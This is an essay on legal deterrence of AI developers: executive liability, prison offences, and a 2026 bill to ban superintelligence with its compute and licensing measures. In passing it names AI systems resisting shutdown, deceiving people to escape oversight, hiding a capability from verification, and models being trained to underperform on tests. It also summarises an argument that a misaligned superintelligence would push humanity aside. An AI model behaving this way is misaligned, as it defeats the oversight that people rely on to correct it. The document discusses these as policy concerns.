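In the example of the developer worth $850 billion, a 50% chance of an $8.3 billion fine was just enough to cancel the $5 billion gain from the shortcut. An executive who owns 0.01% of the shares would also break even, with a $500,000 share of the gain offset by expected losses of $415,000 from the fine and $85,000 from the added risk that the company is destroyed. But if the executive also gets a $10 million bonus for releasing the model on schedule, the executive profits from the shortcut even if the shareholders lose money.

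Executives can also sell their shares or change jobs long before a regulator acts. The European Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, and whoever owns the company by then bears it. Founders with large stakes are closer to the shareholders' position, but not every chief executive has a large stake. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

### Who pays an executive's fine

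A personal fine closes this gap only if the executive pays it with their own money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover its executives' legal costs, settlements and fines if they acted in good faith and had no reason to think they were breaking the law. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can't reimburse executives for the damages they pay it, but it can buy insurance that covers them. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets.

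If an employer or insurer covers 90% of a $20 million fine, the executive pays $2 million. With a 50% chance of being fined, the executive's expected loss is $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million bonus. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the bonus, and the company could easily afford its share.

Lawmakers can forbid companies from reimbursing executives for fines. Britain's financial regulators, for example, bar firms from paying or insuring against the fines that the regulators impose on staff. An employer could still make up for a fine by raising the executive's salary the following year, so a ban on reimbursement also needs some supervision of pay.

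A ban from the industry is harder to compensate for, because the executive loses career and influence as well as pay. John Stumpf, who ran Wells Fargo during the fake-accounts scandal, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine in 2020. For an AI executive who mainly wants to be the person who builds the first superhuman system, a ban might well be worse than any fine. A prison sentence has the same effect while it lasts. Facebook's shareholders claimed that the company overpaid the FTC to protect Mark Zuckerberg. If they were right, companies seem to know how much their leaders dislike personal exposure.

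### New England bankers and their wives' property

How much of their own money managers could lose can affect how much risk their companies take. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied this in New England banks between 1867 and 1880. When a federally chartered bank failed in those years, its shareholders could lose their shares and also owe its creditors up to the shares' face value. Managers normally held shares, so a failure could cost them a good part of their household's wealth.

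How much of their household's wealth bankers could lose depended on when they had married. Under the old rules, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's at marriage, and his creditors could take it. New state laws let a married woman keep her property separate and out of his creditors' reach. This limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, but not of those who had married earlier. Two bankers with equally rich households could therefore have very different amounts at stake.

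To see why this might matter, suppose two bankers each have $20,000 and a wife who brought another $20,000 to the marriage. Each can earn $2,000 from a loan that adds a 7% chance of a failure in which he would lose everything creditors can reach. The banker who married under the old rules, which expose his wife's money too, has an expected loss of $2,800 and refuses the loan. The one who married under the new rules, which protect her money, has an expected loss of $1,400 and makes it.

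Koudijs and colleagues compared banks according to whether their managers had married before or after the change in the law. Banks whose managers had married afterwards

- had higher leverage, meaning that they borrowed more relative to their own capital;
- made more risky and fraudulent loans;
- took longer to admit losses;
- lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878.

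The differences were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. The study found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment, so the region doesn't seem to have gained much from the extra risk.

Wedding dates were not random. Bankers who married later tended to be younger, and younger men may have taken more risks anyway. But youth alone wouldn't explain why the effect grew with the amount of property that the law protected. It is harder to rule out that the law changed who married whom, since a rich woman may have been more willing to marry a risk-taker once he could no longer lose her money. Shareholders who wanted a risky bank might also have chosen managers with less to lose.

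The result fits Shavell's theory and complements Akey and Appel's finding about parent companies by showing a similar effect within households. It is weaker evidence about extreme risks. Bank failures were common enough for bankers to take seriously, and courts could still enforce liability afterwards. An AI executive with a billion dollars may also mind losing half of it less than a provincial banker would have minded losing his house.

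### A crime that requires a bank to fail

Britain chose prison. After the crisis of 2007–08, a consensus formed that senior bankers had escaped personal responsibility, as City AM's *Jail bankers for failure* (2016) recalled on the day the new offence took effect. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* (2013), prosecutors must prove that

- the defendant was a senior manager of a bank, building society or major investment firm;
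- the defendant took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take available steps to stop it;
- the defendant knew at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail;
- the defendant's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position;
- the decision did cause the failure.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, with or without a fine. A bank counts as having failed if it enters insolvency, if the authorities use one of their statutory rescue powers, or if the deposit insurance scheme treats it as unable, or likely to be unable, to meet claims.

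Nobody appears to have been prosecuted under section 36 in the decade since it took effect on 7 March 2016. That is weak evidence either way, because hardly any British banks have failed and the offence has had few chances to apply. The UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank did fail, but the trigger was the collapse of its American parent, and the Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 in March 2023. Some lawyers had expected prosecutions to be rare. A comment in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* called a successful prosecution "very unlikely" because prosecutors would have to prove so much. Knowledge is one of the hardest things to prove. A paper published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cites the director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office as saying that the trail of incriminating emails tends to end in middle management.

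The last element on the list makes section 36 useless against an unrecoverable catastrophe. If Parliament copied the offence for AI and replaced the bank's failure with human extinction, an executive who knowingly ran a 1% risk of extinction would commit no crime in the 99 cases out of 100 where humanity survived. In the remaining case there would be no court to convict them, so the expected sentence would be zero whatever maximum the law set.

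Parliament could drop that element and punish the risk itself. British workplace safety law already does this. An employer commits an offence by exposing people to danger, even if nobody gets hurt, and directors who agreed to it or let it happen through neglect can go to prison. With AI, it would be hard to decide what falls "far below" a reasonable standard, because an executive could call skipping a test normal practice if every leading developer skipped it.

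### False statements and unauthorised training runs

Lying is easier to prosecute than recklessness. The historian James Taylor doubts that Britain needed a recklessness offence, because laws dating from the Victorian period already treat false information in a prospectus or balance sheet as fraud. Courts have used those laws to convict bankers who had been reckless with their shareholders' money. A prosecutor who can show that a director knew the balance sheet was false doesn't have to persuade a jury that the underlying loans were unreasonable.

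In a recent example, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Wells Fargo division that opened the fake accounts, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. She was never convicted of any offense related to opening the accounts. Her sentence of three years' probation is a weak deterrent, but the case did end in a conviction.

For AI, lawmakers could start by requiring chief executives to sign the safety frameworks and model reports that California already demands, and by making it a crime to sign one knowing that it is false. American law has treated company accounts this way since 2002. A chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

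A law like that wouldn't stop an executive who described a large risk accurately and then took it. Making it an offence to train a model above a certain size without permission would stop that executive, provided the regulator had refused permission. Prosecutors would need to show how large the training run was, that no permit existed and who approved the run. A run of that size leaves records of chip purchases and electricity bills, and somebody senior has to authorise the spending.

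| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Before a catastrophe? | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless decision, as in section 36 | Knowledge of the risk, very poor conduct, and a failure that resulted | No | Every gamble that happens to succeed |
| Knowingly false statement | The statement was false and the signer knew it | Yes | Dangers that the company discloses honestly |
| Unauthorised training run | The size of the run, the missing permit and who approved it | Yes | Dangerous runs that the regulator permits, or that fall below the threshold |

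The laws in California, New York and Illinois penalise developers but not their managers. The prison terms in the Senate bill of December 2024 came closer to the third row, but they covered only deployment, not training. S. 5493, a newer Senate bill, attaches prison terms to an outright prohibition.

### Aguirre's proposal

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes liability that depends on the kind of system a developer builds. He worries most about AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of such systems would be strictly liable for harm. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Companies that built more limited and controllable systems would get safe harbours from strict liability.

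The safe harbours are the most useful part because they let executives reduce their personal liability by building something narrower or less autonomous, without having to predict accidents. A company that only wants a tool for designing drugs loses little by accepting those limits. A company whose whole plan is to build a general and autonomous system would have to weigh the liability against the large gains it would give up.

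Liability for harm still applies only after the harm has occurred, so for an unrecoverable catastrophe this part of the proposal has the same flaw as section 36. It could work after a near miss, but even then gross negligence may be difficult to prove. Aguirre argues that nobody can reliably predict what these systems will do. A defence lawyer would make the same argument, because TEPCO's former executives escaped liability by persuading courts that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. A prosecutor would answer that it is grossly negligent to build a machine one admits one cannot predict, and it isn't obvious which argument a jury would accept.

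Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls the same difficulty a "responsibility gap". He considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people who don't know what they are taking part in. The developer couldn't foresee the crime, the user may not have asked for it, and so many people contributed that no single one is clearly to blame. Among other reforms, he argues for strict liability offences for developers where systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew, so gaps in the email evidence wouldn't matter. But it is hard to defend imprisoning someone for an accident they made every effort to prevent. Strict liability is easier to accept when the offence is something an executive fully controls, such as starting a run without a permit.

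Besides liability, Aguirre wants hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and safety guarantees before anyone develops the most dangerous systems. These measures would apply before any harm occurs, and personal sanctions work best against conduct like breaking them.

### Whether prison adds anything to the risk of death

An executive who helps to cause human extinction would die too. Aguirre points out that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction, and they have kept building it. If the risk of dying hasn't stopped them, the threat of a few years in prison might seem unlikely to deter them.

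That comparison of the two outcomes leaves out their probabilities. For an executive who expects to live another 40 years, a shortcut that adds a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 15 days of life. For an optimistic executive who puts the risk at one in 100,000, the expected loss is about three and a half hours. A 50% chance of a five-year sentence means an expected two and a half years in prison. Even if a year in prison is only half as bad as losing a year of life, the threat of prison is about 30 times as bad for the executive as the 0.1% risk, and about 3,000 times as bad as the risk the optimist estimates.

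Rivalry widens the difference. An executive who reasons like the players in Tan's model, where the loss from catastrophe cancels out, gives the 15 days no weight. The executive still weighs the prison term, because obeying the law avoids it whatever the rival does.

All of this depends on a high chance of conviction. At odds of 1%, a five-year sentence means an expected loss of 18 days of freedom, or nine days of life at the same exchange rate, which is less than the expected loss from the 0.1% risk of extinction. A six-month sentence that is 95% certain means an expected loss more than nine times as large. This is the main reason to attach prison to a signed statement or an unlicensed run. The act is easy to prove, the trial can take place before any catastrophe, and nobody has to agree on how likely the catastrophe was.

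Some executives would still deploy despite the threat of prison, because they sincerely believe that a rival is about to deploy a more dangerous system and that beating it would save their own lives along with everybody else's. If an executive has 40 years left to live, a system just over three percentage points less likely than the rival's to kill everyone is worth 1.25 years of life, which offsets the even chance of five years in prison. An executive who also counts the other eight billion people would accept prison for a far smaller advantage. The threat is therefore more likely to deter an ambitious manager who wants a bonus than a founder who believes in a mission. It deters both more effectively if their rivals face the same law, because each side then has less reason to expect the other to deploy.

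A developer that wins may also be able to protect its leaders. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, served four months in prison in 2024 for failing to maintain controls against money laundering. He remained one of the richest people in the world, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. If the government depended on an AI company for its defences, the company's executives might reasonably expect similar treatment.

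### Over-caution, scapegoats and concealment

People who fear prison tend to avoid even lawful conduct that comes close to an offence. If the offence is as vague as recklessness, executives may delay useful and fairly safe products because their lawyers can't tell them what is legal. A clear rule about permits or signed statements reduces this problem, because executives can know in advance whether they have complied. Some excess caution also seems acceptable in this field, given how far the harm to others exceeds a developer's private gain. The New England evidence is mildly reassuring too, since the bankers with more at stake don't appear to have deprived the economy of investment.

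Scapegoating worries me-too regulators less than it should worry everyone else.

A regulator that has copied another country's law can count any conviction as a success, even if the person convicted didn't make the decision. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of concealing a data breach from the FTC. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, although Sullivan had told him about the breach. An AI developer could likewise have a well-paid safety officer sign every document. The law should require whoever can actually stop a model's release, usually the chief executive, to sign for it.

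Convictions can also reduce pressure on the rest of an industry. Taylor argues that highly visible prosecutions defused demands for radical structural reform and so strengthened free enterprise. He counts this in their favour, but it is a drawback if the race between AI developers is itself the problem, because jailing one executive would not remove the competitors or their reasons to hurry.

Some people would refuse the top jobs or move abroad to avoid personal liability. The industry could probably spare a few of them, but the most cautious may leave first, and their replacements may enjoy risk or believe there is none. Narrow offences help with this problem too, because a careful manager has little reason to fear a law against lying.

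Concealment is the most serious of these objections. Section 36 applies only to managers who knew of the risk, so managers have a reason to avoid finding out. An AI executive might prefer that nobody ran the alarming test, or that the team reported the results by phone rather than in writing. The New England study suggests that personal liability doesn't inevitably lead to concealment, since the bankers with less to lose took longer to admit losses. But the bankers in that study could lose money even if they hadn't known about the bad loans.

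Britain's rules for senior bank managers, introduced alongside section 36, deal more directly with managers' ignorance. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if there is no evidence that they knew about it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the rules took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't. An AI law could make one named executive responsible for dangerous-capability tests and treat a missing test as that person's failure.

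## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the argument for prohibition

Under licences, fines and prison terms for false statements, a developer can follow the rules and still build a system it cannot control. A prohibition forbids the system itself, however much the developer would pay to build it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a prohibition, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, aimed at AI that outperforms people in most fields. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

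### What the bill forbids

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The ban also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, as Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* explains.

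An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording might have applied to a model already on sale, OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI released Astra on the day the two announced their plan, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

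The introduced bill has a wide reach of its own, because it also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Teknófilo lists six:

- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it;
- getting into protected computer systems without permission;
- resisting shutdown;
- helping someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- improving itself autonomously;
- deceiving people to escape their oversight.

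Any one of these would be enough to make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This would close the gap that the December 2024 Senate bill left for internal use.

A separate, temporary pause would apply to any "advanced" system, meaning one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. During the pause, developers could not deploy unreleased advanced systems. They also could not train, modify or fine-tune any advanced system, except to remove a precursor capability or disable the system.

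The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so its length would depend on people who might not share the sponsors' aims. A president who disliked the law could appoint a secretary who quickly issued weak rules, while a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause for years.

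After that, a developer would need a permit to develop or distribute an advanced system, and the department would have to approve each release. If a system showed a precursor capability, the department could have it cut off from the internet. The system would then have to be made inoperative within 30 days unless the department verified that the capability was gone. Verification could be very difficult for the last item on the list, since a system that is good at deceiving people might also be good at appearing to have stopped.

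### Who would be punished

The penalties fall on people and companies differently. The table follows Teknófilo's account.

| Who | Sanction |
| --- | --- |
| Decision-makers at authorised companies who recklessly break the law | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| People outside those companies who recklessly break it | The same |
| Other employees | A ten-year ban from the AI industry, with review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers |
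| Companies | Loss of authorisation, and forfeiture of assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, with a right of appeal |

The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", but accounts of the bill differ on what that means. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, written before the bill was formally introduced, explains it as dissolution, the forced end of a company's legal existence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists forced dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* mentions only the loss of authorisation and the forfeiture. The difference would matter little to a company that only develops AI, because either penalty would leave it with nothing to sell. Google's parent company, however, might keep its search and advertising businesses after forfeiture but would lose them if it were dissolved.

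Prosecutors could bring charges before a disaster happened, which they cannot do under the British offence for reckless bankers. They would have to prove recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Proving it should be fairly easy if an executive approves a huge training run during the pause. It is harder with the precursor capabilities, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. An executive could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody expected the model to resist shutdown.

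The ten-year ban may be a stronger deterrent than it seems, because a secret project needs engineers, and each of them would risk a very well-paid career while having a legal way out by reporting the project. Some would probably be glad to report it. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

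### Why no fine would be enough

The best-known case for prohibition is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can be sure what a system will end up wanting. A superintelligence that wanted something slightly different from what its makers intended would have reasons to push humanity aside, and the ability to do it. Developers can practise their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the first superintelligence would be the first real test, and nobody would survive to try again if the methods failed.

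If there is even a decent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it is odd to ask what a developer should pay. A payment normally makes a harmful act acceptable because it compensates the victims or because they agreed to accept it in exchange for the harm. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and the world's eight billion people have not agreed to the risk. Trout's fee, which equals the expected harm, would in principle let a rich enough developer buy the right to risk killing everyone.

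Fines are also suitable only if society can tolerate some violations. Becker's cheapest policy leaves some offences undeterred because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they cause, which is reasonable for tax evasion. But when a single violation may cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, a penalty has to work almost perfectly. Even if a fine left each of five developers with only a 1% chance per year of breaking the rule, the chance that at least one would break it within ten years would be nearly 40%.

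A fine may also lead people to pay and proceed. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six began to fine parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. It was about $3, so the study doesn't show what a fine of $8 billion would do. But California's $1 million penalty is a smaller share of a large developer's revenue than $3 was of most parents' yearly income.

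One can favour a ban without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. Signatories only had to think that nobody can yet show that it can be built this way. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

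### A ban is enforced by bounded sanctions too

A ban relies on penalties to deter developers, and the penalties in S. 5493 are limited. Executives of a developer that broke the law would face at most 20 years in prison. The company would face forfeiture, which can't take more than its assets, whatever the bill calls the penalty. The condition for deterrence described at the beginning therefore applies to a ban as much as to a fine.

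It is a demanding condition when the prize is superintelligence. Suppose a developer worth $850 billion expects to gain $10 trillion, and that the authorities, if they catch it, take the whole company and the gain as well. Leaving aside the developer's fear of its own destruction, it will be deterred only if the chance of that exceeds

G / (G + A) = 10 / 10.85, or about 92%.

Executives who expect to control the most powerful technology in history may doubt that any court could punish them afterwards, and calling the penalty a ban won't deter those who do.

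This reply is correct about the arithmetic but slightly understates the law's deterrent effect. Most people don't see a felony as something they may commit as long as they accept the penalty. Large companies have lawyers, auditors and directors who will refuse to take part in an open crime, even if they would have accepted a fine as a cost of doing business. Their refusal adds a deterrent beyond the penalties in the statute, though it would have much less effect on a founder who believes in a mission.

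### Money, customers and chips

A ban also reduces the developer's gain. Under S. 5493, nobody could lawfully fund a forbidden system, so banks and shareholders would not finance it, and no hospital or software firm could lawfully buy its services. If the developer could use its superintelligence only in secret, and secret use was worth a twentieth as much as open use, the gain would fall from $10 trillion to $500 billion, and the chance of a sanction needed to deter the developer would fall from 92% to 37%. A large fine for building the system without permission would not reduce the gain in this way if the developer could pay it and then sell openly.

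This has limits. A company with Anthropic's reserves could pay for a large training run without new investors. Losing customers wouldn't deter someone who wants power more than revenue. The prize in Tan's model is dominance over a rival, and no statute reduces the value of that dominance.

Physical prevention is the more important addition, because it works even on people who are not afraid of punishment. Suppose ten groups are determined to build a superintelligence whatever the penalty, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. If inspectors stop nine out of ten attempts, it falls to about 5%.

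Computing power is the obvious thing to control because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5493. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full capacity, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group that hid a cluster of that size would make little progress. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit in their book, eight of the best chips of 2024.

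The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since a better algorithm lets a small cluster do the work of a large one. This ban would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect people sharing an idea for a better algorithm.

S. 5493 includes some physical means of prevention. The department would have access to developers' infrastructure and staff, and could disconnect systems. An earlier bill by Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), relies more on physical prevention but is cruder. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. That would slow the growth of computing power, but developers could still train any system they liked in their existing data centres.

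None of this requires a ban. A licensing authority could use the same register of chips and the same inspectors to check that nobody trained a large model without a permit. But a ban makes the inspectors' work easier, because they only have to find out whether a large training run is happening. A licensing authority also has to decide whether the run is safe, which nobody knows how to do.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

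Sanders and Casar describe 20 years in prison as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". But since 2004 the Atomic Energy Act has set a harsher penalty, from 25 years to life, for knowingly taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon. Twenty years is the maximum for a different offence, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme. The nuclear offence requires knowledge, while the AI bill would also punish recklessness, so an AI executive could be easier to convict than a bomb-maker.

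No private company is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but this is weak evidence that the threat of prison deters companies, because governments guard the uranium and plutonium and there is no lawful market for a bomb. If anything, it is evidence for controlling materials and removing customers.

Efforts to keep states from acquiring nuclear weapons have had mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and its inspections probably helped, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and acquired weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world survived those failures because a new nuclear state doesn't automatically start a nuclear war. By Yudkowsky and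 Soares's reasoning, humanity would not survive even one failure of a superintelligence treaty. Their treaty would therefore have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it resembles. It would also have to control chips, which, unlike plutonium, millions of people use for ordinary work.

### Systems that may already be illegal

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list of precursors. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is unclear whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

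Casar might accept this, since he says the bill is meant to halt such capabilities at once. But it makes enforcement harder, because if every leading developer breaks the law on its first day, officials have to choose whom to pursue. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department with so much power over who may proceed could become politicised. That concern is more serious than the article's list of losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, which it concedes do not prove that an AI regulator would fail. A developer with allies in the White House might reasonably put its chance of being sanctioned close to zero.

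If Congress defined each precursor by the result of a particular test, developers would have a reason to train models that do badly on that test, or to avoid running it. The 10^25 threshold is much harder to evade and much easier to prove in court, but it is only loosely related to danger.

### Abroad, or in secret

Critics also say that an American ban would give China the lead. "No serious analyst believes China is debating whether to pause," according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, an attack on the earlier moratorium bill. Like Tan's deposit, a ban that binds only one side can make matters worse if the other side is close behind and less careful. S. 5493 would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the ban would apply at home even if no other country signed.

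Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence nobody can control is no more useful to China than to the United States, so China has its own reason to join a treaty. This argument only works if Chinese leaders believe it, and most American leaders don't seem to. To avoid depending on trust, MIRI's draft treaty would verify where chips are and how they are being used. It would also let members act against any state caught building superintelligence, up to disabling the hardware. Disabling a nuclear power's hardware could start the kind of war that arms treaties are supposed to prevent.

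Secret development is a danger without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous hidden weapons programme, and the convention included no means of checking for one. Large data centres are far easier to find than germ laboratories because of their power use and heat. This advantage will shrink if algorithms keep improving, since the same capability will fit in a smaller building each year.

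### The cost of waiting

People could also die because of a ban. After Representative Yassamin Ansari called for one in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save him. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports the exchange.

The trade-off depends mostly on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could have saved 1% of them, postponing it by one year would mean 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13,000.

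A permanent ban is harder to defend on these terms than a pause. The losses it causes grow every year, while each further year of safety research would presumably add less. The *Statement on Superintelligence* handles this better than the bill because it sets conditions for ending the ban. The difference may be small in practice, because a later Congress can repeal any statute, even one written as permanent.

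### Slowing down instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants strict rules but not a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the outline he published on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and outside evaluators would work at the companies with "employee-like access". He also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

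The waiting period is the most interesting part because it affects the race between developers as well as each developer individually. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every 120 days, a 90-day wait would stretch that to 210 days and cut the pace by 43%. If every company waited, none would lose its place. But a company that secretly used its new model during the wait could gain up to three months on the others, so the rule would need its own sanction. Internal use is also harder to detect than a large training run or a public release, so the embedded evaluators would be essential.

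Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The sponsors distrust such promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and accuses all three of racing ahead anyway. Amodei can now point out that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This gives his position some support, but the delay was voluntary.

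### The next Congress

The bill looked hopeless when Sanders introduced it, because Republicans controlled Congress. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers, and Ansari, who helped introduce the House version, asked her party to make the pause and the ban a priority from its first day in power. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 under new numbers.

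President Trump, who is in office until January 2029, could veto the Act, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release, so he would presumably reject a ban as well. Many Democrats may also hesitate to vote for 20-year sentences and a new cabinet department.

A narrower ban has better prospects. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Casar has talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He thinks some Republicans might support such a bill, which would have to define precisely what it bans. Reason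 found that S. 5493 uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.
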